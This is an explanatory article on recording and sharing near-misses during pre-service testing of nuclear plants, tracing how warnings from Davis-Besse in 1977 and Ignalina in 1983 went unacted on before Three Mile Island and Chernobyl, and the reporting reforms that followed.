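# Recording and sharing near-misses during testing before a safety-critical system enters service

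## Near-misses and the testing stage

A near-miss is an unplanned event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because a safeguard worked, someone corrected the error, or people were lucky. Power plants, airlines, railways and hospitals collect reports of near-misses because near-misses happen much more often than accidents and may have the same causes. Before the Paddington rail crash, which killed 31 people in London in 1999, trains had passed the same signal at red eight times in six years.

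Most near-miss reporting concerns systems already in service, but things also go wrong while engineers are still testing a new reactor, aircraft, medical device or self-driving car. A testing-stage event is any unexpected event, error or near-miss that occurs before a system enters normal service. Companies that build AI models also test them before release, and they too must decide what to record and whom to tell. Much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear power, where the testing stage is called commissioning and follows a fixed order.

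### One valve, four terms

A pressurised water reactor keeps its cooling water under high pressure so that it stays liquid. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high and should close again once it drops. Suppose one of these valves sometimes fails to close.

The fault first shows on the manufacturer's test bench, where the valve closes later than its specification allows. This is a non-conformance, which means that a component, document or result does not meet its specified requirement. Nothing has happened to the plant. Engineers record the non-conformance and then repair the valve, replace it or formally accept it as it is.

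Suppose they accept it. Some weeks later, with the plant cold, a technician notices that the valve needs a second command before it closes. This is a low-level event, a small fault or error below the threshold for formal reporting. Plants collect such events to find patterns. *Low Level Event and Near Miss Process for Nuclear Power Plants*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2012, defines a low-level event as the discovery of a weakness that could have an undesirable effect but has not, because at least one barrier remains. Here the barrier is a block valve, a second valve in the same pipe that operators can shut.

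As the reactor starts up, the pressure jumps and the relief valve opens and stays open. Coolant pours out until an operator sees the pressure falling and shuts the block valve. Water still covers the fuel, and nobody is hurt. This is a near-miss, which the 2022 IAEA glossary describes as a potential significant event that could have followed from what did happen, but did not because of the conditions at the time.

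The same event is also a precursor, meaning an earlier event that forms part of the sequence that later leads to an accident. After the valve sticks, operators could misread their instruments and leave the block valve open, and the core could then be uncovered and overheat. The event is called a near-miss because the plant narrowly escaped, and a precursor because of its place in this sequence. Even the technician's discovery could count as a precursor if the plant had been running for months with a valve that would not close.

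Analysts can define "precursor" narrowly or broadly. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004), written for a workshop on the subject, limited precursors to events in the accident chain. Another paper in the same volume included any situation with some, but not all, of the ingredients of a worse one, and raised the question of whether any serious event had ever lacked a precursor. Almost everything qualifies under this broader definition, so an analyst with limited time needs a cut-off.

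The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a numerical one, set out in its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). When an event such as a reactor trip has occurred, analysts calculate the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that the fuel would have been damaged, given what happened and what else might have failed. When equipment was only faulty, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An increase of one in a million or more makes the fault a precursor. The same threshold applies to events, though it is higher at some plants to screen out ordinary trips. A precursor is "significant" at one in a thousand or more. In September 1977 a relief valve of the kind described above stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the NRC puts that event at one in a thousand.

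The term "near-miss" has been disputed. From 2011 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, published yearly lists of "near-misses" at US reactors. The lists included every event to which the NRC had sent a special inspection team or one of its two higher-level teams, about a dozen a year. The NRC and the industry objected that the word was pejorative. Lochbaum (2015), in *Nuclear Near-Misses*, replied for the group that the word was apt and that the IAEA used it too. He conceded that the group's near-misses are more severe than the IAEA's, because in the IAEA scheme he cited, near-misses are events that a plant reports inside its own company and not to the national regulator.

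That difference matters more than the argument about tone, because a count of near-misses means little unless the reader knows which usage it follows. Under one usage, a country with a hundred reactors has a dozen near-misses a year, while under the other, a single plant that reports diligently might have more than that.

### The order of the tests

Commissioning is the testing of a newly built plant, system by system and then as a whole, before routine operation. The IAEA's *Commissioning for Nuclear Power Plants* (2014) is the international guide to it. The tests should expose the plant to mild conditions before harsh ones.

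1. Single systems. Crews test pumps, valves, power supplies and instruments one at a time.
2. The whole plant without fuel. Cold tests start up the fluid systems and usually put the main circuits under pressure. Hot tests then imitate operation, at typical temperatures, pressures and flow rates. Crews also check the containment building for strength and leaks.
3. Fuel loading. Crews place the fuel according to a written plan while instruments count neutrons. If the count departs from the prediction, loading stops until someone has explained why. With the fuel in place but no chain reaction running, crews check the coolant flow and the control rods.
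4. First criticality, the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Operators approach it in smaller and smaller steps, predicting each time where the critical point lies. If the reactor responds in a way they did not expect, they shut it down at once.
5. Low power. Physicists compare the behaviour of the core with the design calculations, at the lowest power that gives reliable measurements.
6. Rising power. The plant climbs in steps, typically 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100% of full power. The tests on the way include deliberate shutdowns and sudden disconnections from the load.

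Hold points separate these stages, and nobody may pass one until the results have been reviewed and permission has been given. According to the IAEA guide, the plant's operating organisation must approve the review of one stage before the next begins. In some countries the regulator also sets hold points, typically at fuel loading, first criticality and the rise in power. Unfinished work can be carried past a hold point only if the reviewers have accepted it as an open issue with a stage by which it must be resolved.

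Outsiders may also review a system before it enters service. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an industry body, sends reviewers to new plants after the hot tests, one to two months before the first fuel is loaded, according to its *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025).

A hold point is also when a near-miss record is most useful, because those present can still delay the next stage, change a procedure or order a repair. They can act only on events they know about, which is one reason the IAEA guide asks for near-misses during commissioning to be reported as well as test results.

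### A failed test and a near-miss

Tests exist to find faults, so a failed test is often good news. The IAEA's *Commissioning Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) use a light switch as an example. A tester who finds the switch on and the lamp lit has learned little, because the lamp may draw its power from another circuit or the switch may have jammed. In a proper test, the tester starts with the switch off, measures the current, turns the switch on, watches the lamp, and then reverses the step. The tester also checks that no other lamp in the building reacts.

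Suppose a tester flips a switch that should light a lamp. If the lamp stays dark, the test has failed but served its purpose, because the plan allowed for that result and the tester was watching for it. If the switch instead cuts the power to an operating theatre next door, and a backup battery saves the patient, that is a near-miss during a test, because the plan did not allow for it.

The same distinction applies in reactor commissioning. Test procedures should include instructions for results outside the specified limits and state the conditions under which the crew must stop the test. A relief valve that sticks during a test of whether it sticks, with an operator ready at the block valve, is a non-conformance, but the same failure during a turbine test is a near-miss. For both out-of-limits results and unexpected events, the IAEA guide recommends immediate action according to written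 instructions, then a review of the causes and a decision on what to correct.

Preparing for a test can itself create danger, as happened at Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama. On 19 November 1973 the crew was preparing to test a turbine trip with loss of outside power, and had switched the electrical boards to manual so that power would not transfer automatically. Before the test began, the turbine vibrated and operators tripped it. With the boards still on manual, the plant lost outside power. Two cooling systems had reset circuits that needed alternating current, so they could not start until the emergency diesel generators were running. The NRC estimates the chance of core damage, given that event, at three in a thousand.

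Some events are both successful tests and near-misses. At the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, in March 1977, workers bench-tested six steam relief valves. Four did not open, and two opened only at too high a pressure. The test succeeded in finding the faults, but the NRC also lists the event as a significant precursor, with an estimated two-in-a-thousand chance of core damage, because its method counts the risk from a fault over the whole period in which the equipment would not have worked. A failed test at a plant without fuel adds no such risk. After fuel loading, reviewers have to find out how long the plant had been relying on the failed part.

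### Why the stage is unusual

Commissioning puts a plant into states it will never be in again. Crews install special start-up instruments, bypass interlocks (devices that block unsafe combinations of actions), disconnect wires and join others with temporary leads, and they must later undo each change. The trouble at Browns Ferry arose while the temporary arrangement was in place, but at other plants it arises because somebody forgot to remove one or never installed a permanent part. In June 1973, during start-up and low-power tests at Turkey Point 4 in Florida, a disturbance in the turbine valves called for emergency cooling, but all three auxiliary feedwater pumps failed to start because nobody had installed the fuses in their automatic starting circuits. Operators started the pumps by hand.

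Faults such as missing fuses can be overlooked when work passes between organisations. A construction group hands each system to a commissioning group, which hands it to an operating group. Designers, manufacturers and contractors take part throughout. The licence holder remains responsible for safety regardless of the contracts, but the person who notices an odd reading may work for a subcontractor who leaves the site the following month.

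The procedures are new too. Commissioning is done partly to test the operating and emergency instructions, so for a while crews follow instructions that nobody has yet proved on that plant. The crews are also learning, and the IAEA warned in 2018 that experienced commissioning staff might not be available when needed because so few countries had recently built reactors. Financial pressure adds to these difficulties, because a short, predictable construction time is critical to a new plant's finances. Commissioning comes at the end, when delays have already built up and an unexpected result can mean rework, so a worker who reports a near-miss then may delay the plant further.

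Many errors do less harm if they are discovered during testing than at any later stage. Before fuel loading, a mistake can injure workers or wreck equipment but cannot damage a nuclear core. A core that has run briefly at low power also holds much less radioactive material than one that has run for a year.

### The arithmetic of small events

Suppose that one test in 100 produces a near-miss, and that one near-miss in 100 turns into an accident. The chance of an accident in any one test is then one in 10,000. Over a programme of 300 independent tests:

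- chance of at least one near-miss: 1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%
- chance of at least one accident: 1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 3%

The programme will probably produce about three near-misses and no accident. If its managers look only at accidents, they will almost certainly see a clean record, and they will learn little from it. If the tests were ten times as dangerous, with a near-miss in one test out of ten, the chance of finishing without an accident would still be 74%. But there would be about 30 near-misses, and anyone counting them would notice the difference. At the original rate, the managers would need about 30,000 tests, or a hundred such programmes, to have a 95% chance of seeing an accident they could learn from.

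Acting on the reports also lowers the risk. If a single fault causes all the near-misses and the crew removes it after the first one, only that first event could have become an accident. The chance of that is 1 in 100, so the risk for the whole programme falls from 3% to about 1%. If the first near-miss goes unreported, the risk stays at 3%.

All of this holds only if the near-misses and the accidents have the same causes. If the near-misses are dropped tools and the accidents come from stuck valves, a crew can eliminate every dropped tool without changing the chance of an accident. Researchers disagree about how often small events share causes with large ones. The figures also treat every test as equally risky, but the harshest tests come last in commissioning.

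Precursor analysis avoids part of the difficulty by assessing each event separately instead of applying the blanket figure of one in 100. Analysts identify which further failures would have turned the event into an accident and estimate how likely those were. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes the first attempt, which the NRC began in 1979. Reviewers read about 19,400 event reports from US plants for 1969 to 1979 and picked out 169 precursors. They placed each in an event tree, a branching diagram of what could go wrong next, with probabilities drawn from failures that plants had recorded. This gave an estimate of 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, or about one every 430 reactor-years. Sattison cautions against reading a trend into the later figures, because the rules for selecting events and the models both kept changing.

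## Reactor start-up events before Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, 1977 to 1986

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, melted about half of a reactor core. The accident at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986, destroyed a reactor and spread radioactive material across Europe. Before each accident, engineers had encountered a central part of it while starting up another reactor of the same family. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, in 1977, a relief valve stuck open and the crew misread the water level. At Ignalina in Lithuania, in 1983, measurements showed that the control rods, which were meant to stop the reaction, could briefly speed it up. People recorded and shared both findings, but the changes they asked for were not made in time.

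### A stuck valve at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse was a pressurised water reactor built by Babcock and Wilcox, which also supplied Three Mile Island. On the evening of 24 September 1977, its crew was raising its power for the first time and had reached about 9% of full power. A fault slowed one of the pumps that feed water to the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. A protection system responded by closing the main steam valves. The steam generators could then no longer remove enough heat, so the pressure in the reactor circuit rose and the relief valve opened as it should.

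The valve then failed to close. The operators shut the reactor down by hand, but steam kept escaping and the pressure, which had started at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, kept falling. The steam went into a quench tank, which condenses what the valve releases, until a safety disc on the tank burst. The escaping steam cracked a ventilation duct and damaged insulation on a steam generator. After about 20 minutes the crew worked out that the valve was open and shut the block valve behind it. Nobody was hurt and no radioactivity left the plant.

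Investigators found that a relay was missing from the valve's control circuit. Without it, the valve had opened and closed in quick succession until it stuck. As with the missing fuses at Turkey Point four years earlier, the omission came to light only when the equipment had to operate.

The plant superintendent telephoned the regulator's Chicago office at 8:45 the next morning. The NRC then sent its chairman and commissioners a *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1977). Based on unverified initial information, the notification reported the stuck valve, the burst disc and an estimated two weeks of repairs, and stated that all safety systems had worked properly after the shutdown. It did not mention the fact that mattered most for other plants, which was that the operators had switched off the emergency cooling pumps a few minutes into the event.

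### Why the level rose while the water drained away

The operators switched off the pumps because their main gauge indicated that the reactor had too much water. The gauge measured the water level in the pressuriser, a tall tank joined by a pipe to the reactor circuit, with water in the lower part and steam above. The rest of the circuit is normally full of water, so the level in this tank shows how much water the whole circuit holds. The reactor vessel itself had no level gauge.

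The relief valve sits on top of the pressuriser. When it sticks open, the following happens:

1. Steam leaves through the valve and the pressure drops.
2. Hot water elsewhere in the circuit starts to boil. At 300 °C water stays liquid at 150 atmospheres, but it boils once the pressure falls below about 85.
3. The new steam takes up room in the pipes and the top of the reactor vessel, and pushes water along the connecting pipe into the pressuriser.
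4. The level in the pressuriser rises, although the circuit as a whole is losing water.

Low pressure also starts the high-pressure injection pumps, which force fresh water into the circuit. To an operator watching the level, the pumps then appear to be overfilling the system. Operators had been taught to avoid filling the pressuriser completely, which they called "going solid", because without the steam cushion a small change in temperature can cause a large jump in pressure. The crew at Davis-Besse saw a high and rising level and turned off the pumps, as they had been trained to do.

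The falling pressure was inconsistent with the level. The crew could have seen that the water was boiling by comparing the pressure with the temperature, but their procedures did not include this comparison.

### The memoranda at Babcock and Wilcox

*The Need for Change*, the October 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, gives the fullest account of what the manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, did next. The company had sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to investigate the Davis-Besse event. On 1 November 1977 Kelly wrote to colleagues that the company might not be giving its customers enough guidance on the injection pumps. The Davis-Besse crew had stopped the pumps when the level recovered, without regard to the pressure. In a second event there, on 23 October, an operator had prevented the pumps from starting.

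Kelly proposed two rules. Operators should never prevent the pumps from starting automatically except during a normal, controlled shutdown. Once the pumps were running, operators should leave them on until both the pressure and the level were recovering.

Frank Walters, in customer service, answered within days that the operators had responded correctly given their training, which assumed that the pressure and the level would fall together when the circuit leaked. He was also worried about going solid. In *A Little Background*, a much later and openly opinionated retelling, Devanney calls the reply sarcastic and sees a turf war between engineering and customer service. The reply can be explained without a turf war, because Walters was defending the training by relying on its own assumption, which had just proved false at Davis-Besse.

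Bert Dunn, who ran the group that analysed emergency cooling, tried again on 9 February 1978 with a stronger memorandum. Dunn called the matter very serious. Davis-Besse had been at low power with nearly fresh fuel. At full power, with fuel that had been in use for some time, the same actions could well have uncovered and damaged the core. Dunn asked for written instructions that would let operators stop the pumps only under stated conditions. A week later, after talks with customer service, Dunn sent a revised version with a simpler test based on how far the coolant was below its boiling point.

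That was 13 months before the accident. The customer-service managers still wanted to know whether the new rule would make reactors go solid, meaning that the cooling system would fill completely with water. In August 1978 one of them, Donald Hallman, put the question in writing to Bruce Karrasch, a manager on the engineering side. Hallman did not get a conclusive answer, and Babcock and Wilcox sent the instruction to its customers only after Three Mile Island.

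Dunn's proposal was still waiting for a reply to a technical question, and no one at the company was responsible for making sure the reply came by a certain date. The question was a legitimate one, since a circuit full of water has dangers of its own. But the company could have told its customers what had happened at Davis-Besse while its engineers were still arguing over the wording of the rule. The Kemeny commission counted nine earlier occasions on which a relief valve had stuck open at a Babcock and Wilcox plant, and the company had not told its customers about those either.

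### The inspector and the regulator

In January 1978 Sanford Israel, a reviewer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, drafted a note, which Thomas Novak sent out, warning that the shape of the pipe under the pressuriser could hold water up in the tank and mislead operators into stopping the injection pumps too early. The note went to colleagues who reviewed reactor designs, but nobody forwarded it to the plants already running. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public utility, had also worked out from theory that the water level in the pressuriser could mislead operators during a small leak. Babcock and Wilcox had his analysis by the spring of 1978.

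James Creswell, an NRC inspector who covered Davis-Besse from the Chicago office, pursued the matter longest. He was uneasy about the September event and another in November 1977, when the level had dropped off the bottom of the scale. Through 1978 he asked the utility, the manufacturer and his superiors at the NRC whether these events pointed to a wider problem with Babcock and Wilcox reactors. Most of them regarded the questions as answered. In January 1979 he formally asked the agency to pass his concerns to the boards hearing licence cases for similar plants. He then went outside the normal chain of command and met two of the five commissioners, John Ahearne and Peter Bradford, on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident at Three Mile Island began.

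The Kemeny commission found that the NRC collected an enormous amount of information about events at plants but had no systematic way to search it for signs of a general safety problem. The NRC had learned of the stuck valve within twelve hours, but its staff treated the event as specific to one plant and made sure that plant repaired the valve. An inspector who suspected that the lesson applied to other plants had to find people to read about it one at a time.

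### The relief valve at Three Mile Island 2

Three Mile Island 2 also had a warning during commissioning. Its first chain reaction was on 28 March 1978, exactly a year before the accident. The next day, during start-up tests, part of the electrical supply failed, cutting power to the relief valve's control circuit and causing the valve to open. The pressure fell and the injection pumps started automatically. Within a few minutes the crew restored the power and the valve closed. There was almost no heat to remove because the core had barely run.

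The control room had no indicator of whether the valve was open. The plant's engineers later altered the circuit so that a loss of power would close the valve, and they added a light to the control panel. However, the light was connected to the electrical signal that went to the valve. It was on when the signal was to open and off when the signal was to close, regardless of the valve's actual position.

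This corrective action dealt with the fault that had occurred but made a different fault harder to see. On 28 March 1979, with the reactor at 97% of full power, the feedwater pumps stopped, the pressure rose and the relief valve opened. A few seconds later the signal to close the valve was sent and the light went off, but the valve stayed open. For more than two hours, the operators took the unlit light to mean that the valve was closed.

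The events that followed were at first much like those at Davis-Besse. The pressure fell, the injection pumps started, and the level in the pressuriser rose. Within about five minutes the operators had cut the injection back sharply, fearing that the pressuriser would fill completely with water. By the time someone shut the block valve, the top of the core had been out of the water long enough to suffer severe damage.

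| | Davis-Besse, September 1977 | Three Mile Island 2, March 1978 | Three Mile Island 2, March 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power before the event | about 9% | almost none | 97% |
| Why the valve was open | stuck after opening | lost electrical power | stuck after opening |
| How long it was open | about 20 minutes | a few minutes | about 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Injection pumps | operators stopped them | ran | operators cut them back |
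| Damage to the core | none | none | about half melted |

Two differences explain most of the gap between the first column and the last. Three Mile Island had more than ten times as much heat to remove after shutdown as Davis-Besse, and the crew at Davis-Besse found the open valve much sooner. A reactor produces heat after shutdown because fission products keep decaying, and the amount depends on how hard and how long it has been running. Neither difference came from better knowledge or procedures, and Dunn had identified the difference in heat in February 1978.

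The Kemeny commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on early in the accident. Kelly's second rule covered this case, since the pressure was low and not recovering when the operators throttled the pumps. It is less clear that a letter from the manufacturer would have been enough. Operators had been trained for years to avoid going solid, more than a hundred alarms went off in the first minutes, and valves left closed kept emergency feedwater from the steam generators for the first eight minutes. To follow a new rule under those conditions, operators would have needed to practice it on a simulator, and there were 13 months before the accident in which to provide that training.

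### Was the plant rushed into service?

The utility declared Three Mile Island 2 in commercial operation on 30 December 1978, one day before the end of the tax year. After the accident, critics suspected that it had rushed the tests to meet that date. An inquiry commissioned by the NRC and led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin examined this suspicion, among other things. Rogovin and Frampton published the results in January 1980 as *Three Mile Island: A Report to the Commissioners and to the Public*.

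"Commercial operation" is mainly a financial status. It lets a utility start claiming depreciation and tax credits on the plant, and ask state regulators to let it charge customers for the cost. The NRC had already licensed the reactor to run and did not have to approve the date. The programme had also fallen behind because steam safety valves failed to reclose after a shutdown in April 1978, and replacing them kept the plant idle for months.

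The inquiry found that there were real incentives to begin commercial operation, but that the evidence did not show that haste had compromised safety. This leaves open whether it did. The people who accepted the items that later mattered, such as the light on the control panel, seem to have thought them adequate, and no document was found in which anyone knowingly compromised safety to meet a date. But financial pressure would mostly affect small judgements about whether an issue was closed, and people rarely record their reasons for such judgements. There is ample evidence of the manufacturer's silence about Davis-Besse, which was unrelated to the tax year in Pennsylvania.

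### Control rods that added reactivity at Ignalina

The second warning came from a very different type of reactor, the Soviet RBMK, in which graphite slowed the neutrons and water boiled in about 1,660 separate tubes running through the core. Late in 1983, physicists starting up the first unit at Ignalina were measuring the effect of each control rod on reactivity, a standard task at low power. Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from holding steady, and power grows when it is above zero. When the physicists lowered certain rods from the very top, reactivity rose before it began to fall.

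The cause was the shape of the rods. Each had an upper part that absorbed neutrons and a length of graphite, called a displacer, that hung below it on a linkage. When an operator pulled a rod out, the displacer moved into its place and kept water from filling the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the displacer increased the difference in absorption between having a rod in and having it out.

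However, the displacer was shorter than the core, which was 7 metres high. With the rod fully out, the graphite sat in the middle, with about 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the absorber entered at the top and the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite took about three seconds to clear the lower column of water. During that time, the reaction slowed in the upper part of the core and sped up in the lower part. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group usually known as INSAG-7, calls this the "positive scram" effect. A scram is an emergency shutdown.

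The measured effect was small. According to a letter of 2 February 1984, available in an unofficial translation on the website Forgotten Chernobyl, a single manually controlled rod added at most 0.01β of reactivity, and 24 emergency rods moving together added 0.03β. β is the share of neutrons that emerge with a delay after fission. Power grows slowly enough to control as long as reactivity stays below β, but can multiply within a fraction of a second above it. The emergency rods added about 3% of that threshold. When the crews dropped all the rods at once, including many that were already partly inserted, they saw no increase.

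The website introduces the letter as the work of Ignalina's operators, but it came from the design institute in Moscow that was responsible for the reactor, and its deputy head, Y. M. Cherkashov, signed it. The mailing list included the directors of the Ignalina, Kursk, Smolensk and Chernobyl plants. Cherkashov told them that the effect was "a known phenomenon" and that decisions on it had already been taken. The letter proposed several measures:

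- leave no more than 150 rods fully withdrawn in a reactor of the Chernobyl type, and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core;
- lengthen the linkage between absorber and displacer, so that no column of water remained under the graphite;
- return to an earlier design without displacers, in which a thin film of water cooled the channel;
- reduce the height of the core to 6 metres.

### What the plants and designers did with the warning

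Chernobyl's fourth unit was starting up at the same time as Ignalina, and its physicists measured the same effect themselves, so they did not need a letter to learn of it. A Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg described this in a report that the IAEA printed as an annex. The committees that supervised the two start-ups proposed remedies. On 23 December 1983 the Kurchatov Institute, the scientific manager of the design, warned that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might add reactivity, and that further study would probably "reveal other dangerous situations". It asked for better control rods, an analysis of accidents using the rods' measured behaviour and, until then, a limit on how many rods could be fully withdrawn.

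The designers had known of the problem even earlier. In February 1977 the chief design engineer proposed that an emergency signal should also drive a set of short rods into the core from below, to cancel the effect at the bottom. Most RBMK units, including Chernobyl 4, never received this change.

None of the measures proposed after the 1983 tests was in place by April 1986. The designers had not changed the rods, and the plants' operating instructions did not include the promised limit. The Shteynberg commission found that the control-room staff did not know that the position of the rods determined whether the emergency shutdown would work. According to the IAEA advisers, there seems to have been a widespread view that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur. The measurements could be read that way, because the measured effect was small in a safe, fresh core and a complete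 shutdown had gone well.

The warning itself was also flawed. Cherkashov wrote that the effect would appear only when the power was concentrated towards the bottom of the core. Before the Chernobyl accident the power had two peaks, with the higher one near the top, so an engineer who took the letter literally might not have recognised the danger. The proposed limit of 150 withdrawn rods was weak. Shteynberg's commission calculated that a crew could have respected it while leaving the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core, when the existing instructions already required 15.

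In November 1975 a fuel channel ruptured at the first RBMK, near Leningrad. The following year the Kurchatov Institute called for an additional, faster emergency shutdown system, and a commission set up by the responsible ministry recommended further calculations to check whether the existing system was adequate. Shteynberg's commission concluded from this that the ministry's experts had understood that the design was at fault. The official explanation, however, was a manufacturing defect in the channel. Those running the other RBMK plants did not learn the real causes, and the IAEA group found that the Chernobyl staff knew neither the nature nor the causes of the accident.

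### A postponed start-up test

The Shteynberg commission held that a test like the one that ended in the Chernobyl accident should have been part of the trials before operation. If a plant loses its outside power, its diesel generators need some time to start. The designers intended the turbine, still spinning under its own momentum, to power some of the pumps in the meantime. A 1982 trial at Chernobyl 3 had shown that the current did not last long enough. Chernobyl 4 nevertheless entered service in December 1983 without having passed this test, and its staff returned to it later.

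Physicists had measured the core when it was fresh, but by 1986 its composition had changed. A new RBMK core contained some 240 extra absorbers, and with them in place a loss of water slowed the reaction. As operators gradually replaced the absorbers with fuel, the effect reversed, and more boiling increased the power. Losing all the water would have added four to five β of reactivity. Control rods in the core counteracted this effect, so withdrawing them made it worse.

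The crew had planned to run the test on 25 April with the reactor producing at least 700 megawatts of heat, out of a full power of 3,200. The controller of the Kiev grid asked for a delay, and the reactor ran at half power for many hours. Just after midnight the power fell almost to nothing, for reasons that investigators could not fully establish. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core, and the operators had to pull out more and more control rods to bring the reactor back to 200 megawatts. They went ahead with the test at that level. The IAEA advisers judged that changing the test on the spot was the most reprehensible thing the crew did.

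What mattered now was the operating reactivity margin, which is roughly the absorbing power of the rods still in the core, counted in whole rods. Calculations made after the accident show how an emergency shutdown depended on it:

- with a margin of about 30 rods, the shutdown slowed the reaction strongly;
- with about 15, it took away less than one β in the first six seconds;
- with 7, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

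Just before the test, the margin was between six and eight rods, and the rules required a shutdown at 15. The operators broke this rule, but they probably did not know how low the margin was, because the computer that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each result. They had also learned to think of the margin as a way to keep the power evenly spread, and the instructions did not explain what the rule protected.

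The test began at 1:23:04 a.m. on 26 April. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later alarms registered a rapid rise in power, and the reactor was destroyed seconds later.

### What started the explosion

The IAEA group wrote that nobody knows for certain what started the power surge at Chernobyl. The pumps were slowing down, so more of the water turned to steam, which probably added some reactivity. The rods then added more, the effect found at Ignalina, and the group called this "probably a decisive contributory factor". Shteynberg's commission went further and concluded that the accident began when the operator pressed the button. It had found no rise in power before that moment, though it could not establish why the operator pressed it.

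Three Soviet models of the first seconds disagreed, giving peaks in power of 3.5, about 9 and about 80 times the starting level, and none reproduced the alarms that the instruments recorded after three seconds. The design institute, which had an interest in finding another cause, concluded from its own work that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel and that something else, such as failing pumps, must have contributed. The commission replied that in four years no organisation had published proof of any such additional cause.

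The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International has also described the initiating mechanism as debated, with boiling at the bottom of the core and the rods as the two candidates. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, Dyatlov (1995), the plant's former deputy chief engineer, rejected even the revised international account as inaccurate. He had been in charge of the test and had gone to prison for it, so he was not neutral, but he was well placed to know what the instructions had said.

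The advisers thought the final trigger did not really matter, because the defect existed and could have caused the accident. That is a fair judgement on the designers, but the trigger matters somewhat more when assessing whether acting on the Ignalina warning would have prevented the disaster. If the rods were decisive, a new linkage could have prevented it. If boiling was decisive, the rods would have needed to stay deeper in the core. A strict limit on withdrawal would have achieved this, but the proposed limit of 150 would not have guaranteed it.

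Soviet experts also left the rod defect out of the first official account, which they presented to an international meeting in Vienna in August 1986. They described the accident as an extremely improbable series of violations by the staff. Valery Legasov, deputy head of the Kurchatov Institute, told reporters that the designer's only guilt was failing to foresee "the awkward and silly acts of the operators", according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The advisory group accepted most of this account in its first report. Western analysts then found that the published figures did not produce a large enough surge, looked for an additional mechanism and identified the rods. Soviet experts confirmed the effect in 1987. In its revised report of 1992, the group moved much of the blame from the crew to the design and withdrew several of the violations it had listed, but still called some of the operators'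 critical actions badly judged.

### Passing a warning on and acting on it

The two warnings failed at different points. At Babcock and Wilcox, Kelly and Dunn understood the danger and had a remedy, a page of instructions, but the company never sent it to the utilities. The Soviet design institute did write to the plants, describing the effect, attaching proposals and promising changes, but neither the institute nor the plants carried them out. Better distribution would have helped at Three Mile Island, but Chernobyl's director was already among those sent the warning.

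Both warnings reached people senior enough to order a change. The NRC's commissioners had a notice about Davis-Besse, and the heads of several Soviet plants and institutes had Cherkashov's letter. But the operators who would have to deal with the fault did not know about it, and nobody in either country checked whether the control room instructions had changed as a result.

The regulators could not make up for this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was independent and had an inspector who kept raising questions, but it had no office for comparing events at different plants until after Three Mile Island. The Soviet nuclear regulator was only three years old in 1986 and was part of the same state that built the plants and sold the electricity. On paper, it could object to a reactor that broke the written safety rules, but it had allowed the Chernobyl design.

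The remedies were quick once the Soviet authorities were willing to apply them. Less than a month and a half after the Chernobyl accident, they announced that the remaining RBMK reactors would keep all their long control rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core, which meant moving the upper stop. They also doubled the minimum margin to 30 rods. New rods without the column of water underneath came later, as did a separate shutdown system that worked in under 2.5 seconds instead of 18.

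## How nuclear plants came to record events during commissioning, 1979 to 2026

Before 1979, engineers had few people outside the plant to tell about unexpected events during reactor startup. Over the following decades, regulators, utilities and international agencies set up several channels for reporting them, and the IAEA eventually recommended that plants record near-misses during commissioning too. US law covers only the more serious events. Most near-misses stay in a plant's own database or in exchanges that outsiders cannot read.

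### Testing for surprises

In 1980 the US regulator drew up an action plan in response to Three Mile Island. The part known as the NRC's *Task I.G* dealt with tests before operation and at low power. Under its first item, new plants had to run extra low-power tests so that their crews could practise handling unusual events. The second item was about finding faults. The Kemeny commission and the Rogovin inquiry had each suggested that plants widen their tests to look for unexpected behaviour, and the NRC staff estimated whether this would be worth the cost:

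1. US reactors had run for 565 reactor-years and had gone through about 270 of the rarer disturbances, such as a sudden loss of coolant flow. In at least four well-known cases, including Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, the plant had behaved in a way nobody expected. The staff guessed that the true number was about ten.
2. Plants had learned from these cases, so the staff halved the rate for the future, to about one surprise per 100 reactor-years.
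3. One surprise in ten would damage the core, and one in a hundred would melt it.
4. Wider tests would catch half of the problems. They would take two weeks per plant, and replacement electricity would cost $300,000 a day. For 57 plants the total came to about $240 million.

This is roughly 108 man-rem avoided per million dollars, where a man-rem is a unit of radiation dose summed over everyone exposed. The staff put the plausible range at 3 to 4,000 and gave the item medium priority. They admitted that their frequency estimates had no firm basis and said the tests would not have been needed if good estimates had existed.

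NRC staff arrived at the number of past surprises in the list by taking four well-known cases and guessing at the rest. The NRC already had computer files of events at US plants, but the staff found it impractical to search them for unexpected behaviour.

In 1984 the NRC closed the item by changing its review plan for safety reports and its inspection manual. Plants now had to look more carefully for unexpected events during start-up, but telling other plants about them was a separate problem.

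### INPO, WANO and the IRS

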